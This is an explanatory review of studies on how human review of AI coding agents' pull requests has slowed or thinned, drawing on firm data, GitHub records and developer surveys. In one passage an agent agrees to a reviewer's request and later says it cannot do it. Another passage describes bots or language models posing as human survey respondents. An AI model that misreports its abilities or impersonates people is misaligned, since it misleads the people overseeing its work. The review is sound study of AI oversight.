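Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, used the same kind of design to compare firms instead of developers. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, distinguishes assistants, which complete code written mostly by people, from agents, which write and submit code from a prompt. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the researchers worked out when each firm adopted these tools from direct measures of AI use and activity on GitHub. In an earlier post on Jellyfish's website, they had used the date a firm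 began using a business licence for either of two AI tools. A firm's adoption date doesn't show how many of its engineers use the tool, so the estimates describe the effect on the whole firm, including people who don't use it.

The paper's figures have changed between versions. The figures for the 14 November version come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a blog post by a software developer who had read that version. News articles from October, including TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, describe an earlier version.

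| After a firm adopts coding agents | October news reports | Woodruff's account of the November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | More than 700 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time until merge (October) or approval (November) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

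All the effects grew between versions. The November version has five more months of data but fewer firms, so the researchers must have changed which firms they include. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and the exact sizes of the effects may change again, but the direction of the results for review is the same in both versions.

In the October version, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Woodruff splits the later estimate into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, and the active review, which took 58.5% longer. He also reports that firms moved people into review, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%.

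Two days before his post, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without reading. After seeing the study, he withdrew the claim and concluded that a typical firm "responds by reading harder". The labour figures only partly support that. Firms had 35.7% more pull requests to review and used 43.4% more labour, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so labour per line hardly changed.

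The 58.5% increase in active review time therefore can't be mostly reading. If each pull request had taken 58.5% more of reviewers' working time, the firms would have needed 115% more review labour, not 43.4%. Most of the increase is probably time when a reviewer is waiting for an answer to a question, or when the author has replied but the reviewer is busy with something else.

The increase in comments may also come partly from AI. According to UA.News, AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes theirs, human comments rose by only about 4%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) gives better evidence that people were checking carefully. It reports that the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. This doesn't show that reviewers became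 stricter, since the code may have got worse. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's own model, the incoming changes are of lower quality than before.

Woodruff also reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. This limits how quickly a firm can add review capacity. If only three people understand the billing system, hiring ten more engineers doesn't help with reviewing its migration until some of them have learned how the system works.

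The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Firms were producing 44% more code, so each line may have had fewer bugs. But people only report the bugs they run into, so little-used code will get few reports. The study has no data on outages or other incidents. An engineer in one of its 21 interviews described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Woodruff mentions this only as an anecdote.

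Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject because its customers pay to find out where their engineering work gets stuck. When it presented a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it advised managers to map their bottlenecks and measure more than coding speed. It also wrote that pull requests were moving through companies faster, in line with its own data. Chen and Stratton's later results on agents show the opposite. The type of tool might explain the difference, because code from an agent gives a reviewer more to check than a few lines completed by an assistant.

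Other vendors report similar delays. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, LinearB analyzed 2.7 million pull requests and found that those from agents waited more than five times as long for review as others. However, LinearB sells tools to fix this problem, and agents' pull requests may wait longer partly because no particular person is responsible for them.

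Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate software output up to 2031, and Woodruff reports the results for two scenarios. If review stays at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year. Output levels off in the slower scenario because, under the production function described earlier, more code adds little when the human effort that turns it into finished software is fixed.

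The size of the gap gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, but the simulation doesn't show how they should do it. A firm could write better tests or make changes easier to understand, or it could approve more changes automatically. Woodruff points out that both approaches would shorten the time to approval in the same way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, overall times fell while those for careful review stayed high. A firm that approved more changes automatically would also lose the reviewers' objections, which Woodruff thinks explain why reported bugs didn't increase.

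### From written code to released software

Unlike the other two studies, Demirer and colleagues' working paper of 27 May 2026 follows code from the first line to a finished release, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Infobae's October article mentions more than 500,000 developers, so the researchers seem to have enlarged the study since May, and newer figures may differ.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Both had to be about equally active on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it. Comparing adopters with people from the same week who hadn't adopted a tool would have been less reliable, because many of those people were privately using AI. But anything else that changed within the year could look like an effect of AI, so the researchers also applied the method to coding tools without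 AI as a check. People may also start using a tool when they begin a big project, which the matching on recent activity is meant to account for.

The study covers autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
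| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Much of the drop happens before any review could take place. Lines of code rise about seven times as much as pull requests, so the average pull request must be much longer. Reviewers would have 2.5 times as many pull requests but, if they read every line, about 17 times as much code to read. The 17-fold figure is probably too high for most companies. Chen and Stratton found only 44% more code after a firm adopted agents. The difference may arise because many employees at such a firm hardly use agents and because public projects on GitHub include many experiments.

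The rest of the drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, happens at stages that involve human work such as review. But developers also have to test the software, decide what should go into a release and fix problems that users report. Many people on GitHub work on their own projects, and nobody else reviews their code. The elasticity of 0.25 comes from fitting the production model to the whole pattern of shrinking gains, so it could reflect a shortage of reviewers or a shortage of good ideas for products.

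The figure for releases may also be too low for agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't publish software themselves. The 30% gain comes from the other tools, with 10% from autocomplete and a further 20% from agents that work alongside the developer. If delegating work to an agent gives a developer more time to prepare releases, the 30% figure leaves out that gain. Some projects may also take months to release code that already exists, so part of the gap might close with time.

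Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores, but use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. A larger share of apps failed to find even a small audience. Faster review wouldn't have helped these apps much, because they lacked users.

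The researchers can only infer quality from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for their own use. A billing system, for example, wouldn't appear in an app store or have public releases on GitHub. The records from Jellyfish's customers are more relevant to that kind of software.

### Why review thinned in one company and slowed in many

The results for the 655 firms and for the single company are more similar than their main findings suggest. In the company, changes with a human comment also took longer than before, and AI-written changes got more comments than other changes by the same author. Where people still reviewed carefully, they behaved much like the reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms. The difference was the large number of changes in the company that were approved without comment or got no human review.

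The other firms may have had such changes too. Chen and Stratton's figures, as Woodruff gives them, include the time to approval and the number of comments, but not the share of approvals without comment. A pull request that sits in a queue for two days and is then approved without comment counts as a slow review. Many such approvals, combined with a few long discussions and some AI comments, could raise both time and comments per change while most changes get less attention. Longer approval times alone therefore don't show that anyone read more closely, though the rise in rejected changes suggests that many people did.

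Firms can also differ widely from the average. If one firm in ten let a third of its changes through unread, the average firm could still have slower reviews and more comments. The company that He and colleagues studied could have been part of Chen and Stratton's sample without changing the result.

The difference is probably also due to the amount of added work. Pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company. In the October version of Chen and Stratton's paper, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees doing reviews by 14%, so each reviewer had only about 8% more. The comparison is rough, because Chen and Stratton's method removes growth that all firms shared, while the company's figures include it. Still, a reviewer can handle 8% more work by staying a little later, but has to skip something when the work doubles. If this is the explanation, other firms might move towards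 silent approvals as their agents produce more.

Management policy may matter as much as the volume. The company had a public target for merged pull requests, and a reviewer who holds up a colleague's change makes both of them look less productive. It also paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted and let an automated system approve some changes. Its managers could have moved people into review instead, as many of the firms Chen and Stratton studied did. The study by He and colleagues can't separate the effect of these policies from that of volume, because the policies applied to all the company's developers.

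Neither sample is typical of software firms. He and colleagues call their company a near-best case for AI, with many new repositories, and regard its productivity gains as an upper bound. Woodruff suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. They can see when reviews take too long, and might respond by giving reviewers more time or pushing them to approve faster. Firms that don't track review are missing from the data, and some may have stopped reading code without noticing.

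The available measures of quality, reverts in one study and bug reports in the other, hardly changed however reviewers responded. The thinner reviews may have done little harm, or both measures may be too crude to detect it. Chen and Stratton probably already have the data to narrow this down. They could count the silent approvals at each firm, check whether their share rises with the load per reviewer, and then see whether the firms where it rose most had more bug reports a year later.

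## Public records of agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Few companies let outsiders read their code reviews, but anyone can read those of public projects on GitHub. Researchers can compare thousands of projects there and read the reviews as well as count them. The records also cover open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers and can't move staff from coding to review the way the firms Chen and Stratton studied did.

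These records don't show private reading. Some of the agents' work is also hard to identify, because developers often submit it under their own names. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 53% of reviewers' comments on known agent pull requests were on those that developers had opened from their own accounts. Researchers recognise these by a branch name or the agent's signature in the description. If the developer removes such marks, researchers count the work as human.

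Most of the studies below draw on AIDev, a public dataset of about 932,000 pull requests, and look only at projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They often analyse the same pull requests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Much of the data dates from 2025, and the agents and the way people use them have changed since.

### How many pull requests get a human comment

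*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev. Of these, 61.4% had no review comments, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and people took part in the remaining 15.9%.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read it and silently approved it, so people may have reviewed some of the other 84%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 79% of pull requests had no human-written comment by April 2026, although people had reviewed 68% of all pull requests. Measured by comments, public projects look fairly similar to that company.

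For some projects, AIDev includes both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The table compares them, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Who commented | Agents' pull requests, all projects (33,596) | Agents' pull requests, shared projects (9,616) | Human pull requests, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
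| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, people took part in about 30% of pull requests, whether a person or an agent had written them. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where people took part in about 10% of the agents' pull requests. AIDev has no human-written pull requests from those projects, so nobody can tell from these data whether their maintainers review agents' work less than human-written work.

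The comparison depends on separating human work from agents' work. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests that AIDev had labelled as human but that agents or other automated accounts had created. Any they missed are still in the human group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Reviewing the code or directing the agent

Some human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to software rather than reviews. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments by word patterns and checked 800 by hand to confirm that this worked. Of the 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests, 28% gave instructions to an AI agent, such as asking it to fix a failed check, and another 7% were commands to other automated tools. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to agents, compared with under 2% on human-written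 ones.

The remaining 65% includes criticism of the code, but also "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). It probably includes some instructions to agents too, because the search looked for an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "run". *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) quotes a maintainer telling the agent Devin, "Don't edit this file at all", which a search for the agent's name would miss.

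People wrote about 0.43 comments of this remaining kind per agent-written pull request in the shared projects and 0.74 per human-written one. The difference may mean that people examined the agents' code less, but human authors also write "done" and "thanks" when they reply to reviewers. On an agent's pull request, the agent writes those replies, so they don't count as human comments.

Reviewers also seem to talk to agents differently. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) classified comments people made on particular lines of code. Reviewers asked for clarification in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agents' code. They were more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. Reviewers may see little use in asking an agent why it did something, but they may then learn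 less about the assumptions behind the code.

### Merges within a minute

People merged some agent-written pull requests on GitHub faster than anyone could have read them. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that people merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests within a minute of opening them. The median one changed 68 lines, which would take about eight minutes to read at 500 lines an hour.

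Codex wrote about 9,350 of the roughly 9,540 pull requests merged within a minute. People merged 42.9% of its 21,799 pull requests that quickly, compared with 2.9% for Claude Code, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Developers usually open Codex pull requests from their own accounts, so many of them may have read the code before opening the pull request and then merged it themselves. Others may never have read it, and the merge times don't show which happened.

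Dao and colleagues describe agents as succeeding immediately on narrow tasks and often failing when a reviewer wants changes, but their figures support this only in part. Maintainers accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that weren't merged instantly. Of 2,364 pull requests that had received human feedback, 3.8% were abandoned, meaning that they were rejected and the agent added nothing for more than 14 days after the feedback. Agents evidently had more trouble once a discussion began, but most pull requests were still merged.

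### Predicting which changes will draw comments

Dao and colleagues also tested whether information available at submission could predict how much discussion a pull request would attract. They counted each pull request's comments and reviews, including automated ones, and defined the top 20% as high-effort. Their model's inputs included the number of lines and files changed, the file types, the length of the description and whether it included a plan.

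The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen one that wasn't high-effort. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.96 when it was trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones. Using size alone gave 0.93. Maintainers who looked only at the highest-scoring 20% of pull requests would have found 69% of the high-effort ones.

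For projects that the model hadn't seen, the full model's AUC fell to 0.83 and that of size alone to 0.65. Size can't predict the number of comments well without knowledge of local habits, because a 300-line change might attract a dozen comments in a project with strict maintainers and none in one where the author merges her own work. The text of the description was almost useless for prediction, with an AUC of 0.52 for a language model trained on code.

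Other information helped identify high-effort pull requests even among those of similar size. For pull requests with about 124 to 324 changed lines, the researchers picked the 20% that seemed most likely to be high-effort. When they used size alone, 33% of their picks were high-effort, compared with 50% when they used the full model.

Dao and colleagues call the number of comments and reviews a direct measure of maintainers' attention. They checked that leaving out automated messages hardly changed which pull requests counted as high-effort, but they couldn't check for reading that left no comment or review. If a large change is so tedious that a maintainer merges it after a glance, its effort score will be low. Because the model predicts how much people will write, it would then learn that similar changes need little effort, even if people should read them closely.

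### More comments but faster merges

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from popular Python projects with 2,275 merged human ones, sampling equal numbers from the same project and period. On average, people merged pull requests from all five agents faster than human ones, but those from four of the agents drew more comments.

The table shows the size of these differences as Cliff's delta. For comments, every agent pull request is paired with every human one, and delta is the share of pairs in which the agent's has more comments minus the share in which it has fewer. Zero means no overall difference, and a negative delta for merge time means that people merged the agent's work faster. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 0.05 level.

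| Agent | Delta for comments | Delta for time to merge | Estimated share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.05 | −0.02 | 84% |
| Codex | −0.15* | −0.21* | 74% |
| Cursor | 0.24* | −0.07 | 64% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.28* | −0.20* | 60% |
| Devin | 0.37* | −0.09* | 43% |

Only Copilot's pull requests had both clearly more comments and clearly faster merges than people's. Devin's merged faster by a negligible amount, and Codex's got fewer comments than people's. For all agents together, the median pull request had one comment, the same as for people. The mean was 2.24 for agents and 1.54 for people. A few long discussions raised the agents' mean, and their most heavily discussed pull request had 90 comments, compared with 29 for the most heavily discussed human one.

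A pull request can also get more comments and still merge faster, because most of the time before a merge is spent waiting. Suppose a reviewer leaves one comment on a colleague's change. The colleague is busy and answers the next day, and the reviewer merges the change 28 hours after her comment. An agent might reply in five minutes, get something wrong, and need three more corrections, but its change could still be ready within an hour. The agent's pull request may have taken more of the reviewer's attention despite merging much sooner.

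Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also suggest that people tend to give agents well-defined tasks that are quick to check, such as updating documentation. The comparison also leaves out rejected pull requests. In the same projects, maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests, a higher share than for most of the agents. If a reviewer spends an hour on Devin's work and then rejects it, that hour appears in neither the comments nor the merge times of this sample.

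Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects, of which only 6,519 were about agents' code. They found 11.8% more comments per conversation when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human code. Human code averaged 1.76 comments per conversation, so the difference is only about one additional comment for every five conversations.

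Agents probably wrote the additional comments. Each reply by an agent counts as a comment, and agents replied in about two-thirds of the conversations that a person had started about their code. Agents therefore wrote at least 0.66 of the roughly 1.97 comments per conversation, and people wrote at most about 1.3. The 1.76 for human code includes replies by the person who wrote the code, so Zhong and colleagues' averages don't show whether reviewers wrote more or less about agents' code than about human code.

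Some of these conversations wasted the reviewer's time. In one with 16 comments, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed but later said it couldn't create pull requests. Much of the discussion had nothing to do with whether the code was correct, although it counts as thorough by number of comments.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led directly to a related change in the merged code, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. However, two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code hadn't ended at that point, because the agent replied. About half of those that had ended led to a change, similar to the rate for human code. The lower figure therefore isn't good evidence that reviewers' comments on agents' code are less useful.

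### Reading beyond the changed lines

A reviewer often needs to know about code that the pull request doesn't touch. In one project, an agent had rewritten part of a function, and the reviewer commented only that the agent should use "rootedParentOf", a helper function that already existed in another file. The reviewer couldn't have learned about the helper from the changed lines alone.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, a program searched 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests for names of files, functions and other items, and checked whether these already existed elsewhere in the project. It found a match in 6.5% of the comments. When it looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, 1.1 to 1.4% of comments matched by chance.

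In a checked sample, about 82% of the references the program found on agents' pull requests were genuine, but it found only about 59% of all genuine ones. Correcting for both errors puts the true share nearer 9%.

The odds that a comment referred to outside code rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 5% of comments refer to outside code in a project with 300 files, about 6.6% would in one with 3,000. Most of the rise was between small and medium-sized projects. Above 1,500 files, the estimated factor was 0.97, but the interval (0.67 to 1.41) is too wide to show whether the rise continues.

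This supports the view that the number of changed lines understates what a reviewer has to know. The effect is modest, though, and the study measures what reviewers mentioned, not what they read. A reviewer who opened ten other files and found no problem would leave no reference to them. A large project also has more existing functions to mention, so the rise doesn't prove that each reviewer needed to read more.

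The study gives little reason to think that agents need more of these pointers than people do. In its main comparison, the odds rose 1.15 times as steeply with project size for agents' pull requests as for human ones. The ratio fell to 0.99 when the analysis adjusted for which agent wrote the code and in which month, and it was 1.06 (interval 0.92 to 1.22) in a comparison within the same project and month. The human group may contain unrecognised agent work, and the program missed more references in that group, so a small difference could be hidden or exaggerated.

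### Comments, merge times and errors

The quality of review is hard to judge from these records. Codex's pull requests, for example, drew fewer comments than other agents', and people merged many of them within a minute. Yet *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that people reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. People may have given Codex easier work, or checked its work before opening the pull requests. But a low revert rate can hide many errors, as it did at He and colleagues' company.

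Merge time is no better a guide, because it includes the wait for a reviewer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that Claude Code's pull requests had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours.

Many corrections also don't appear as comments, since a developer may simply fix the errors herself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those only after people had revised them. It also cites a study of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. Somebody may have read the code and found a serious flaw, or may just have lost interest.

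What happens after a merge is more informative, but it doesn't settle how well people reviewed the code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched the projects' histories for bug fixes and traced the repaired lines back to the pull requests that had last changed them. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs at about the same rate as human ones, or slightly less often. But people had already rejected or corrected some of the agents' work before the merge, so similar rates afterwards don't mean that agents originally made as few mistakes as people. The search also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", as Rahman and colleagues' search did.

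*Who Finishes the Job* (2026) improves on keyword search by having people and a language model check whether a later change repaired an agent's merged work. It also cites a study in which people changed agents' merged code less often than human-written code, but their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Counting edits alone can therefore miss a higher share of repairs.

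## Surveys and interviews with the people who review

Comments and merge times can't show whether a reviewer understood a change, so several research teams and companies have asked reviewers directly. The answers help explain why people skip code, but they are a poor guide to how much code people read carefully, because reviewers often don't notice when they stop paying attention.

### Falling behind

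Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited 124 through LinkedIn posts and referrals, which mainly reached people in North America, and then 79 from elsewhere through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. More than half (55%) found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

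When asked how they review AI-written code, 63% of developers said they compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines and 38% rely on automated tests. Another developer helps 21% of them, and another AI tool helps 12%. Inspecting the changed lines is the most basic form of code review, and 44% didn't report doing it, though some of them may read whole files instead.

About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write for them. At least 42 of them must also have agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. They may read carefully and fall behind, or they may use "carefully" to mean something less than reading every line.

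Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In the delegation model described earlier, a person who rejects an agent's work has to do the task herself, so she is more tempted to accept doubtful work when the task is long.

Most respondents (83%) said agents reduce their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do, so the rest could easily miss side effects such as a deleted database row.

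*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail. Another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, according to 68% of respondents.

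CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if managers believe that people can't cope. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, has a similar interest. Sonar (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 developers, some of them from its own user forum, and announced a "verification bottleneck". But Wu and colleagues, university researchers with no review tool to sell, heard much the same problem from their respondents.

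The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who pays for the survey. Kerner cites a survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, in which 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year ago. In Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), 29% of 500 engineering leaders said they were spending more time on code review. A developer who now reviews more AI-written code and less human-written code could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Leaders may also know less than developers about how reviewers spend their time.

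### What developers read and what they skip

Interviews give a better idea of how reviewers decide how closely to check code. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 decided partly by what the code was for. One read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

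Besides relying on passing tests, the developers used three other shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They skimmed the names of files and functions, or the agent's summary, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Each shortcut saves time but lets through a particular kind of error. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function but not a refund that is a cent short. A good plan doesn't show that the agent followed it. People who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One interviewee, a developer who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although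 two agents can make the same mistake.

Some developers felt they had to review the whole change again after each fix, because the agent might have altered something else. If the engineer did this after each of two rounds of fixes to the billing migration, she would read 7,200 lines instead of 2,400. Review tools can show just the lines that changed since the last version, but she would still have to check whether those changes affect code she has already approved.

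Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave agents small tasks. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because it finished quickly. The interviews therefore can't show which shortcuts people use to review six hours of an agent's work, though reviewers would have more reason to use shortcuts then.

### When somebody else's agent wrote the code

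The engineer who delegates the billing migration benefits from the agent and also reviews its work. But in an open-source project, a stranger can have an agent write a change and leave the review to a maintainer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries about this, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Since such pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had seen an increase in the number needing review. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%. One respondent gave the example of a submission that saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

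Rahman and colleagues call this burden "reviewability debt". It arises when a pull request looks complete but nobody has explained its purpose, checked it properly or agreed to maintain it, so the reviewer has to do that work or reject the change.

They also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight kinds of change.

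| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The biggest drop was for reorganised code, where the author claims that the code's behaviour hasn't changed and the tests may not be thorough enough to confirm it. Respondents already wanted explanations for almost all security-sensitive changes, whoever wrote them. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship because the question about human-written code always came first and the one about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

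Reviewers try to shift some of the work back to the author. Two-thirds wait for automated checks to pass before they begin, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a pull request if its AI-written description is vague or generic. About half are more likely to do so if the author hasn't split up a very large change. But an agent can easily write a convincing description, so respondents pay more attention to the author's behaviour. When judging newcomers' AI-written pull requests, 82% give a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

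These defences can also leave newcomers with less help. Some reviewers said they now write shorter, more checklist-like comments and do less teaching when a pull request looks like unedited AI output. A beginner who used an agent but understood the result could lose that help too. Only 13% would close such a pull request outright, and 56% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understand it. Overloaded maintainers may be harsher in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 281 project policies on AI contributions in which aggressive closure was the most common countermeasure.

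Companies often haven't settled who is to blame for errors. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

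### Why practitioners think reviews get shallower

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to turn such complaints into a testable theory. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. The model then labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100, attaching a quotation to each label. The researchers used these labels to build a causal map by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links.

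On this map, a growing volume of code makes reviews shallower in two ways. Reviewers have less time for each change, so they skim. They also spend more of the day reviewing and less writing code, which many enjoy more, so they lose the motivation to review well. Polished code also gets a shallower review because it looks safe, although reviewers who distrust AI output read more closely. When no person decided how the code should work, the reviewer can't ask anyone why it works that way.

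The map also contains a feedback loop in which shallow reviews leave people less able to review the next change, because they learn how a system works partly by reviewing changes to it. If the engineer only glances at the billing migration before approving it, she will know less about billing when the next agent changes it. This could matter a great deal at firms like those in Chen and Stratton's study, where people who already knew the code did most of the reviews.

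A link on the map means that practitioners claim an effect, not that anyone has measured it. People with strong opinions write more posts, some articles are vendors' marketing, and language models may have written some of the text. Wu and colleagues' survey slightly supports the first part of the map. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approve code they don't fully understand (a correlation of 0.24). But one survey can't show which came first, and a third factor, such as a tight deadline, could cause both.

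### What people say and what the records show

Surveys and company records both show that reviewers have more to do. Half of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. The records of the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* show both increases too, which makes the respondents' impressions believable even though a sponsor paid for the question.

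The sources conflict on how much of the code people read. In Harness's survey, 57% of engineering leaders said a human reviews every line of AI-generated code. In LeadDev's, 82% said developers manually review most or all of it before merging. At the company, by contrast, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review by April 2026, and about half had only a silent approval.

Some of this conflict comes from the word "most". A respondent whose team reads 60% of its AI-written code can truthfully say the team reviews most of it. Some also comes from differences over who counts as a reviewer. A developer who reads her own agent's code before submitting it may call that a manual review, but a record of colleagues' reviews won't include it.

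Agarwal and colleagues ran into this problem in public GitHub data. About 40.1% of agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no reviewer but their author. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review was over 50% in mid-2025, but by early 2026 it had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The company's decline in human review may therefore not be typical. But neither set of records supports the claim that people read every line.

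### Who answers, and what they can know

None of these surveys used a random sample. Rahman and colleagues gathered 3,873 public email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn. If they wrote to every address, fewer than 7% of those people replied. People with strong opinions about AI-written pull requests, for or against, were probably more likely to answer. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users of agents, which left out developers who had stopped using them.

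Paying respondents can also attract rushed or automated answers. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept about a third. They removed 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and five more because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The screening probably also removed some real developers who work fast, but the two recruitment channels produced results in the same direction.

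Survey respondents can be honest and still wrong about themselves, because they can't report lapses they don't notice. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In the same team's experiment, participants were usually confident even when they had missed a silent defect. LeadDev's respondents sounded less confident, but they were describing AI-written changes in general, and a reviewer can doubt her understanding of agents' code as a whole and still feel sure about a particular change.

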